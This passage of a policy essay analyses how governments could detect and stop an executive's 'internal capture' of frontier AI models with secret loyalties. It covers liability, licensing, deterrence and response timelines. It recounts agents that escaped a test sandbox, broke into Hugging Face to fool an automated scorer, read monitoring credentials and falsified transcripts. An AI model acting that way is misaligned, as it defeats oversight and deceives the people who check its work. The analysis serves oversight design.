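The draft's liability rules may be less helpful. They would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. A model captured by an executive does what the executive intends, so the company could argue that the rule does not apply. A victim might reply that the company never intended the executive's plan. The court would then have to decide whose intentions count, though any liability would still fall on the developer.

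SAFE's sponsors also promise civil penalties. Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. The emergency power is useful against capture only if the Secretary can act on a danger that looks political, because a secret loyalty might threaten nobody's life before someone activates it.

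The same difficulty affects narrower proposals. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A model secretly loyal to the developer's chief executive could fall outside all three categories. The draft would also override some state laws.

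The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm. Such an order could work well against a runaway model, because the company would want to obey. If the chief executive were misusing the model, officials would be relying on that same person to shut it down, and they would need an independent way to check that every copy had stopped.

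Congress is far from passing any of this. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, and Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version.

### The case for and against licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer may not go ahead until a regulator approves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models.

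In a coalition letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argues that companies cannot be trusted to set their own safety rules. It asks the Senate for binding government standards and independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment.

The best argument for licensing as a check on internal capture is that it gives the regulator leverage. A developer that cannot earn money from a model without a licence has a strong reason to open its records, and the regulator can demand lasting conditions in return for the licence. These could include requiring several people to approve access to the model without safeguards, or storing fingerprints of its weights outside the company. The regulator could also suspend the licence if the company refuses to answer questions, which is much quicker than proving in court that an executive planned a coup.

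Critics object that officials would not know what to approve. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which favours private verifiers, points out that experts still "can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". This is a serious problem when testing for secret loyalties, because auditors have missed them even in small models. A licence might then reassure customers about a model that nobody has properly checked.

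Staffing would be a problem too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that an approval requirement works only to the extent that CAISI has the people and tools to keep pace with every release. It adds that with roughly five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Independence is a good reason to prefer government evaluators as a check on capture, since companies might otherwise pay their own evaluators, as Anthropic's draft would allow.

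Licensing can also favour large companies, which can pay for lawyers and withstand delays. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes this complaint about the unpublished federal framework, which open-source developers had largely not seen. If licensing left fewer rivals of similar strength, capture would be more dangerous.

The James Madison Institute warns that a regulatory choke point will become "a tool of political power" for whoever controls it later. It prefers that companies voluntarily share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which needs no new law. That could work with a cooperative company, but an executive who had captured a model could withhold it.

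In the United States, courts may treat some code and AI outputs as constitutionally protected speech, so developers could challenge a licensing statute as a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before publication. To survive that challenge, the statute would probably need clear standards, short deadlines for licensing decisions and a right to go to court.

Licensing releases can also make exclusive access worse, because only insiders can use a model while officials review it. Most customers waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, which is probably harmless, but a review of several months when AI is advancing quickly could give a company's leaders a large private advantage. If Congress wants licensing to help against capture, it should therefore require a licence for extensive internal use as well, or at least restrict what insiders may do with a model during the review.

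The Center for American Progress recommends that Congress give the executive branch a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, a more limited measure than licensing. Restrictions would be subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn them. Officials could act in an emergency without holding up every release, but the proposal would not provide the routine checks that might help them detect one.

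### Why punishment alone deters poorly

Most laws now in force punish a developer after it breaks a rule. This works reasonably well against an ordinary company, which expects courts and regulators to still be able to punish it, but someone who succeeds in seizing power may escape punishment because of that success.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *G* be the value of success to the insider and *s* the chance of it. If the attempt fails, the authorities catch and punish the insider with probability *d*, and the penalty costs *F*. The expected gain is *sG* and the expected penalty is (1 − *s*)*dF*, so the attempt pays when

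*sG* > (1 − *s*)*dF*, or equivalently *s* > *dF* / (*G* + *dF*).

Suppose success is worth 1,000, the penalty costs 100 and the authorities catch 90% of those who fail. The threshold is 90/1,090, so a chance of success above about 8% is enough. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody can measure what power is worth to a particular person. Changing them shows which changes help most:

| Change | Chance of success above which an attempt pays |
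|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| The authorities catch everyone who fails | 9.1% |
| The penalty doubles | 15.3% |
| The penalty is ten times as large | 47.4% |
| Success is worth ten times as much | 0.9% |

Catching every failed plotter would barely change the result, because the authorities already catch most of them. A much larger penalty would help, but the law can hardly go beyond life in prison, while the gain from controlling a government has no obvious limit.

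An embezzler faces very different odds, because taking the money doesn't disable the police. Suppose the authorities catch 90% of embezzlers whether or not the theft succeeds, recover the money and impose the same penalty. The theft is then worth attempting only if *s* × 0.1 × 1,000 exceeds 0.9 × 100, which requires a chance of success above 90%. The gain, penalty and rate of detection are unchanged, but the threshold rises from 8% to 90% because the authorities can still act after the theft has succeeded.

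Real executives may not coolly multiply probabilities as the model's do. Many have comfortable lives and would dread prison far more than these figures suggest, which is reason for some optimism. Others are overconfident and may see a 3% chance as 30%. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, a 2013 review of research on ordinary crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much better evidence that the likelihood of being caught deters people than that longer sentences do; for a plotter, the relevant likelihood is that of being caught before the plot succeeds.

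Company fines make *F* smaller still, because the plotter pays only a fraction of them. If a chief executive owns 2% of a developer, a $1 million California penalty reduces the value of that stake by about $20,000. The EU's maximum fine for a company with turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, and the same executive's share would be $30 million. A fine of that size might persuade a company to improve its documentation, but the executive's loss would be small compared with the gain of lasting political power.

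### Personal liability

Under criminal law, an executive who hacks a government agency, defrauds a customer or lies to a federal investigator can already go to prison, whatever happens to the company. But some dangerous conduct is not clearly criminal, such as keeping unrestricted use of a model for oneself or training it to favour one's own interests. The state frontier AI laws and the EU AI Act make the company responsible for managing such risks, so no particular person is accountable for them.

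Financial regulation offers a model for holding individual executives responsible. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of American listed companies have had to personally certify their companies' financial reports, and a wilful false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. Britain's Senior Managers Regime assigns defined responsibilities to named people at a bank, and regulators can fine them or ban them from such work.

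If regulators asked developers every quarter who can use their best models without safeguards, the law could require the chief executive to sign the answer, with criminal penalties for knowingly leaving someone out. It could also require the head of security to sign separately. The law should forbid companies to reimburse signers for any fines.

Personal liability will probably deter helpers much more than the leader. Suppose an engineer would gain only 50 from a successful capture, perhaps as a promotion, and faces the same penalty of 100 with the same 90% chance of being caught after a failure. Helping is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 64%. A leader can find the attempt attractive at a 20% chance of success, when every potential accomplice would be foolish to join. The leader could offer accomplices more money, but anyone approached might report the plan. AI agents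 weaken this protection because they do the same work and the threat of prison doesn't deter them.

There are good arguments for keeping managers' criminal liability narrow. Experts disagree about what is safe, so honest managers make mistakes, and a threat of prison for poor judgement would drive away the careful people a developer most needs. It could also encourage executives to avoid written records or to blame junior staff. Limiting the crime to knowing concealment, false certification or deliberate bypassing of safeguards would avoid most of these problems.

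### Powers used beforehand

Punishment raises the chance of success a plotter needs before an attempt is worthwhile, and safeguards can push the actual chance below that threshold. If the threshold is 8.3%, someone with a 20% chance of success would go ahead. If independent approval for access and an outside check on the weights cut that chance to 5%, the same person facing the same penalty would do better to stay honest. Such requirements also protect against people whom no punishment would deter, because they may make the attempt fail.

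American bank regulators have preventive powers over individuals. They can remove an officer for serious misconduct and ban that person from the industry. If the bank or its depositors need immediate protection, they can suspend the officer while the case continues, and the officer has ten days to ask a federal court to lift the suspension. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 gives regulators equivalent powers over AI executives.

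If an insider is suspected of capturing a developer, suspending that person's access to its systems would suit the case better than the usual choice between a fine and a ban on the whole model, because the company could keep serving its customers. The regulator would have to make sure the suspension worked, since a chief executive may have spare accounts, loyal deputies or an AI agent that still follows old instructions. It could appoint an outside specialist to revoke the suspect's credentials and tell the company's cloud providers whose commands to stop accepting.

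The law should require stronger evidence for more disruptive orders. An unexplained gap in the logs could justify an order to preserve records and suspend one account for a few days. An order to halt all training should require stronger evidence, such as a written instruction to plant a loyalty in a model or deployed weights that don't match their fingerprint. In both cases a judge should be able to review the order quickly, but the company should have to obey it until the judge rules.

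## Whether governments can act in time

Even an order that a company must obey at once does little good if it arrives after the damage is permanent. Oversight succeeds only if the government responds to the first observable sign of capture before the capture is complete.

Response time has four stages:

- Detection ends when someone has noticed the sign and told an official.
- Verification ends when officials know what the sign means and who is responsible.
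- Decision ends when officials have chosen a measure and are satisfied that the law allows it.
- Enforcement ends when the measure actually restricts a person or a model.

The condition is therefore

detection + verification + decision + enforcement < capture time.

Officials can draft an order while they are still checking the evidence, so the real total may be somewhat shorter than the sum.

The condition also limits how far apart inspections can be. Suppose capture takes 20 weeks and the last three stages take 12. An inspector who visits every ten weeks may not see a sign that appears the day after a visit until the next one. Detection then takes ten weeks, the whole response takes 22, and the order comes two weeks late. Visits would have to be less than eight weeks apart.

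### From a stray note to a planned investigation

No one has measured how long a real internal capture takes. The best-documented emergency inside a frontier developer occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. It ran the agents with reduced safeguards in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a package service called Artifactory. They found that they could use it to leave each other messages, and later to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They mainly wanted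 to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives dates for most of the technical steps, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds an alert in June to that timeline. The official response came later.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the first sign |
|---|---|---|
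| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in Artifactory | 0 |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet; around this time an internal team notices such access and the message board | 14 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | 46 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after Artifactory fails; it later rebuilds the service and resumes testing | 54 |
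| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | 60 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible | 65 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects an alert from the day before to Hugging Face | 69 |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility | 70 |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general ask OpenAI to stop the tests | 83 |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | 104 |
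| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | 106 |
| 9 October | The European Commission says it has sent its first requests for information | 150 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations | 206 |

Detection went badly inside OpenAI. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the internal team had seen in May. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. OpenAI took three more days to discover that the intruder was its own test. Hugging Face, the victim, did better, catching the attack with its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes this detection and says that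 the company had reported the attack to law enforcement.

Once OpenAI looked in the right place, it established the cause in about a day. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated independently, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and had over a thousand unredacted transcripts. Their terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, so they could not judge how its managers had handled the earlier warnings. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so an investigator who relied on those logs alone would have had some of the facts wrong.

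Disputes then arose at the decision stage over what the law covered. A California official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this was at least arguable, because nobody had been injured and it was unclear whether the agents' behaviour met the law's test for reportable deception. Officials would often need the results of an investigation to know whether a company had to report the event.

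Other officials acted without a report. The Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) sent a letter on 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), their main request was that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it had them under control. The request was not binding. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena that requires a response to the state's investigation but does not restrict what OpenAI may test. California's attorney general also opened an investigation.

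In Europe, the AI Office had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also broken into outside systems, first gave it documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. In December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and the decision to open proceedings could slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests.

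By 4 December, almost 21 weeks after the break-in, no published government order had made OpenAI change how it tests its models.

### What an accident can show about a capture

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. The company began shutting down the evaluation on the day of the July alert, later took the main model out of research use, and invited outsiders to study what had happened. An executive who had captured a model would keep it running and keep outsiders from investigating.

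Officials responded slowly partly because of this cooperation. By the time they knew whose agents were responsible, OpenAI had ended the danger itself, so they had little reason to hurry. Officials can move much faster when they think a threat is ongoing. The June export controls took two Anthropic models off the market almost immediately, but officials acted that quickly by doing very little verification.

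In other ways the Hugging Face case was much easier than a capture would be. The attack was noisy, and the victim had good monitoring and strong reason to call the police. Less conspicuous incidents took longer to become public. Mission Local cites a Reuters report from early September that agents linked to OpenAI had hijacked a German website in May, an incident nobody had disclosed until then.

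The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. They were trying to pass a test, but a person directing similar agents could use such access to hide activity from the people who might raise an alarm. At least some monitoring data therefore has to leave the company as it is created, before anyone inside can edit it.

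### Madoff's account number

Bernard Madoff paid old clients with new clients' money for years and invented the trades that supposedly produced their returns. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, first warned the SEC about him in 2000, and in 2005 sent a much longer warning that listed about thirty red flags. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency had received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations without uncovering the fraud (*Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, 2009).

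In May 2006 Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the Depository Trust Company, the central institution that holds American securities. He expected to be caught, because the company's records would have shown that he didn't own the shares he claimed. The investigators never checked his trades with it. In December 2008 Madoff confessed to his sons, who told the authorities on 10 December. The FBI arrested him the next day.

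Detection was early, at least from 2000, and enforcement took a day once the facts were clear. Verification failed for more than eight years, largely because the SEC kept asking the suspect for evidence instead of checking an available independent record. For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalents to that record are fingerprints of model weights stored elsewhere and bills from the companies that rent it computing power. Neither would reveal a secret loyalty as plainly as an empty account reveals missing shares, but both are quick to check.

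The delay cost Madoff's clients billions of dollars, but a court could still sentence him to 150 years in prison.

### Inspections timed to the danger

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its safeguards glossary sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion. These goals roughly follow the estimates and help determine how often inspectors visit.

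| Material | Estimated conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as pure compounds | 1 month |
| The same elements in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The match is imperfect because a state that already had the metal could finish the parts weeks before a monthly inspection. The goals also cover only detection and leave no time for governments to agree on what to do. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, and the agency's board declared the country in breach in April 1993. Governments negotiated for years and obtained a partial freeze of the programme, but they could not enforce a solution, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, 13 years after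 the warning.

A regulator could still copy the method. It would estimate how quickly a developer can train a successor to its best model, work out how many successors a plot would need, and set the interval between inspections accordingly. If the developer's research doubled in speed, the interval would halve. The IAEA has an advantage because physicists understand fairly well how long it takes to make bomb parts. Any estimate of capture time would be much rougher, and the regulator would have to update it at least once a year.

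### How quickly capture time could shrink

Early on 11 July, one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to make the company's server return unrelated data. Another was running commands on the servers that afternoon, and by the next day the agents had administrator-level control across several clusters. Hugging Face also used AI in its defence, reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. AI can therefore speed up detection and verification as well as attacks, but it does much less to speed up a legal dispute over the research exemption.

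But hacking is only a small part of capture. The larger question is how fast a company could produce new generations of models if AI did the research. In October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the writing of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI goes from outperforming the best human programmers to outperforming people at everything in less than a year.

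Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made a more formal estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They modelled what happens once AI can do all the research that improves AI, with no increase in computing hardware. They thought it about 60% likely that this would compress more than three years of progress at the recent pace into less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten years. If every step sped up equally, a capture that would take two years at the recent pace would take about eight months at three times that pace and about ten weeks at ten times.

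There are good reasons to doubt such speeds. AI research needs experiments, which use scarce chips, and a million automated researchers could be left waiting for the same machines. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this with data from four AI companies. They found that extra researchers could easily make up for a shortage of computing power in one version of their analysis, but not in another that allowed for the growing size of the experiments that matter. They had too little data to tell which version is right. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast is evidence of real acceleration, but much less than Davidson and Houlden's 3-to-1 or 10-to-1.

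Steps outside the company may not speed up at all. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025) argues that organisations adopt AI over decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because people have to change their habits, rules and equipment. An army that takes three years to approve a new system would also delay a plotter. This protection disappears where an agency already uses the developer's models and accepts regular updates, because the next update can deliver the disloyal version.

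### Two years or eight weeks

Suppose an executive arranges for a model to be trained with a secret loyalty and wants to pass that loyalty on through four generations of models. After the fourth generation, every model of comparable ability has the loyalty, including those the government would use to search for it. The first observable sign is a training run that belongs to no approved project.

In the slow scenario, people still do much of the research, each generation takes six months, and capture takes two years. In the fast scenario, AI agents do the research, each generation takes two weeks, and capture takes eight weeks. Government agencies in the fast scenario already use the company's models and install updates automatically. No developer has publicly shown anything close to a two-week generation, so the fast scenario is an assumption near the extreme end of the forecasts.

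The Hugging Face case gives a rough idea of how long each stage of the response takes. About ten weeks passed between the first sign and OpenAI's disclosure, five more before the independent report, and another 14 before the news that the Commission was preparing to investigate. That last stage was still unfinished, so 14 weeks understates the time the authorities need. Enforcement never happened, so the table assumes four weeks for it.

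| Stage | Length | Week in which it ends | If capture takes 104 weeks | If capture takes 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 weeks | 10 | In time | 2 weeks late |
| Verification | 5 weeks | 15 | In time | 7 weeks late |
| Decision | 14 weeks | 29 | In time | 21 weeks late |
| Enforcement | 4 weeks | 33 | 71 weeks to spare | 25 weeks late |

In the slow scenario, even a sluggish government has ample time to act if somebody notices the capture. The last three stages take 23 weeks, which leaves up to 81 for detection. A company that fights every request in court might double those 23 weeks to 46, leaving 58 for detection. The typical fraud in the 2024 survey of fraud examiners lasted about a year before anyone found it, so a capture as hard to spot would leave officials about six of those 58 weeks to spare. Many frauds last longer, and a capture as well hidden as those would be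 detected too late.

In the fast scenario, the eight-week deadline passes before detection is complete. Even if an employee reported the training run on the first day, verification at the Hugging Face pace would finish in week five, and the deadline would pass three weeks into the decision. If the company also resisted, verification alone could easily take all eight weeks, because officials would be arguing over access to the weights and training data.

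A government that had prepared could act much faster. Suppose an automatic notice or an embedded examiner cuts detection to a week, verification takes two weeks because officials already have access to the records, and decision and enforcement together take one. The total is four weeks, half the capture time. The last three stages take three weeks, so detection must happen within five, which makes a monthly check barely frequent enough and a quarterly summary too infrequent.

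Two weeks is an optimistic estimate for verifying a secret loyalty, given how often auditors have missed one. But officials could act before proving the loyalty if they had enough evidence to justify a temporary measure that keeps the situation reversible while they continue to investigate.

### Continuous access

Standing access shortens both detection and verification. An examiner who already has an account, a desk and a list of approved training runs can ask about an unexplained run the same day. An official without this access has to find out what records exist, demand them and wait for the company's lawyers to respond. The Commission spent weeks on this even with two companies that had volunteered documents.

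The SI Force has begun to work on earlier warnings. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that one of the Force's leaders, Emil Michael, will build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and similar problems. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. A reporting system could save weeks after an accident, when the company wants help. In a capture, the executive responsible would not send a report, so it would have to come from software or an examiner.

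Examiners also need their own tools. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. A government office that discovered this problem during an emergency would lose days. If it relied on a model made by the developer under suspicion, it could not trust the answers.

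### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is a rule, adopted before any emergency, that links a specific observation to a specific action. With a trigger, people can debate what to do while nobody is in a hurry. American stock exchanges use one to halt trading. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day before mid-afternoon, trading stops for 15 minutes, and no official has to decide whether the fall is serious.

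When the 27 June alert came, OpenAI's on-call staff had to use their own judgement, and they decided the evaluation could continue. A trigger might instead have required any sealed test with unapproved internet access to stop until someone outside the team allowed it to restart. If that rule had been applied when the internal team noticed such access in late May, it would have stopped the agents about six weeks before they entered Hugging Face's servers.

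Triggers for capture could include these:

| Observation | Immediate action | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights in use do not match the stored fingerprint | The company must keep both versions and all related records | An examiner accepts the explanation |
| Someone uses a model without safeguards and without a second approval | The account loses access | An approver who does not report to that person confirms the need |
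| A large training run matches no approved project | The run pauses, and the company saves its current state | The examiner has seen the data and the purpose |
| The examiner loses access to the logs for more than a day | Large training runs pause | Access returns, with the missing entries |

A government can reasonably pause a run on weak evidence, because if the run turns out to be innocent, the company loses some time and expensive computing power but can resume from the saved state. If missing a capture would be a thousand times as bad as a needless pause, a pause is worthwhile even when the chance of a plot is only slightly above one in a thousand. A government would need far better evidence to close the whole company, and false alarms would quickly discredit a rule that required closure.

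Bank regulation shows the danger of relying on a measure that changes too late. Since 1991, American law has required regulators to take increasingly severe action as a bank's capital falls. Once its tangible equity is down to 2% of its assets, they must normally take it over within 90 days. After the financial crisis, the Government Accountability Office found that these triggers had not prevented heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund, partly because capital tends to fall only after a bank is in serious trouble (*Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness*, 2011). AI regulators who waited for deaths or damage would also act late, because unapproved access and unexplained training come earlier.

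Someone plotting internal capture can read the rules and would try to stay just inside them. An executive might split one large training run into many small ones, or get the project approved under an innocuous name. Legislators could make public the actions that follow a trigger but let examiners change the exact thresholds without warning. Even predictable triggers would force the plotter to involve more people or take more time, and either would give others a better chance to notice.

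### Emergency orders with review afterwards

When a situation fits no trigger, an official needs the power to act first and defend the decision later. Bank regulators have this power and practise using it. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on Thursday 9 March 2023, and California's regulator closed the bank the next morning. The same supervisors had been slow for months to act on its underlying weaknesses. They moved quickly this time because the facts were clear, their legal power was undisputed and their staff had used the procedure many times.

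Courts can be nearly as quick. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order normally lasts no more than 14 days, which would just cover the two weeks of verification in the prepared scenario. But the government needs a legal claim, and it may not have one against an executive who has kept a model for private use.

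An emergency order does little good if officials don't yet know what to stop. In the fast scenario, suppose an emergency power cuts decision and enforcement to one week. Detection still takes ten weeks and verification five, so the order takes effect in week 16, while the capture takes only eight weeks.

### Slowing development and keeping clean copies

The other way to meet the condition is to make capture take longer. If a rule required at least six weeks between generations, the four generations in the fast scenario would take 24 weeks. A prepared government would then have 20 weeks to spare, though one that moved at the Hugging Face pace would still be nine weeks late.

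Support for slower development grew after the incident. By September more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown, Mission Local reports, and OpenAI had delayed its frontier training runs while it repaired its security. But a general slowdown would delay the benefits of better models for everyone. If only the careful companies slowed down, a less careful one could gain the kind of lead that makes capture most dangerous. A plotter might also train the next generation secretly, so a slowdown needs much the same monitoring as the other remedies. It does make that monitoring easier, because a large secret run uses computing power that somebody has to supply and pay for.

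Keeping clean copies of models is a cheaper way to lengthen capture time. Developers could deposit encrypted weights of each major model, along with the training data that shaped its character, with an institution outside the chief executive's control. A plot would then have to corrupt or outlast those copies before it became irreversible. The copies would attract thieves, so several institutions should hold parts of the key. The copies would also become less useful as newer models surpassed them, and restoring an old model would not remove anyone who had already used a newer one to gain political power.

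### The 18-month wait

The SAFE AI Act draft would supply much of the missing preparation, but most of its requirements would not take effect until 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law on 1 July 2027, which would be fast for a bill of this size, they would start in January 2029, about ten months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

Some of the wait is reasonable, because CAISI would have to write rules, hire examiners and build secure offices, and an unprepared regulator could do harm. But for most of those 18 months, the officials who could already issue emergency orders would have no evaluators inside the companies to tell them that an order was needed.

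Congress could bring forward the parts that need little preparation. Developers already know who can use their best models without safeguards, or could find out within weeks. In the same time, they could start preserving logs and storing fingerprints outside the company. A handful of examiners could start work at the largest developers before CAISI finishes its standards for testing models. Developers could also invite examiners in before any law passes, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already done with METR.

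## When the overseer is captured or abuses its power

Examiners with standing access and officials with emergency powers can stop an internal capture only if they want to. A developer might win them over, so that they ignore the signs. Officials might also use the same powers to take control of a developer's AI for themselves. Protecting against one of these failures can make the other worse, because a regulator strong enough to resist a rich company would also be useful to a president who wanted control of the company's models.

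### Donations, lobbying and jobs

AI companies and their investors became major political donors in 2025. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes most state regulation of AI, started that August with backing from the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump.

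Anthropic also funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI regulation. The two sets of donations may offset each other in a vote on a general AI law, but they don't in a decision about whether to investigate one company, because a politician who wants strict rules may still be slow to investigate a developer that helped pay for their campaign.

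None of this proves that money changed a law. New York weakened its RAISE Act after industry groups lobbied against the stronger version, but the final text also matched California's law, which gave the governor an ordinary reason to prefer it.

The prospect of a job is a less visible kind of influence, because officials who expect an offer later may avoid annoying the people who might make it. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the federal AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. That October Rishi Sunak, who had founded the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. He said he would give his pay to charity, and the British appointments watchdog advised him not to lobby the government for either company. There is no sign that Kelly or Sunak did the companies favours while in office.

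Other officials already have a stake in the industry when they take office. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, had kept at least 449 investments in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest and said he had followed the ethics rules.

### A regulator on $10 million a year

CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year. Its British counterpart's budget is about eight times as large, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI's whole budget would pay 18 Anthropic engineers at their self-reported median of about $557,000.

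Congress may raise the amount. In June 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit on how many technical experts it may hire.

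CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of CAISI's parent institute took over as acting director. By August, CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why.

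The other overseers have different constraints:

| Overseer | Resources | Competing work |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year | Standards and research as well as testing |
| AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, by the European Commission's count | Research funding, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act |
| California | No new agency; SB 53 divides the work among three existing ones | Fires and earthquakes, general law enforcement, and the state's own computer systems |

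OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people. An understaffed overseer has to ask the company to explain its own tests, and an official who cannot check an explanation usually has to accept it. This is probably the most common way for an overseer to lose its independence, and it can happen without any corruption. Bank examiners lost their independence this way when they came to rely on the banks' staff.

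Developers don't always want a weak regulator. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, perhaps because a competent tester causes fewer delays than an overwhelmed one.

A government may also hesitate to act because it needs the company's products. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. xAI received its contract about a week after its chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages on X. Each contract was worth up to 20 times CAISI's annual budget, so the Pentagon has far more money at stake in buying models than CAISI has in testing them.

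### Why a head of state may be as dangerous as a chief executive

According to Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, heads of state and company leaders are the people most likely to attempt one. A president can make AI systems personally loyal without hiding it, and can give a respectable reason for doing so. In one scenario, an army buys robots to replace its soldiers during a crisis. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief without specifying which takes priority, and some of the robots later carry out an illegal order.

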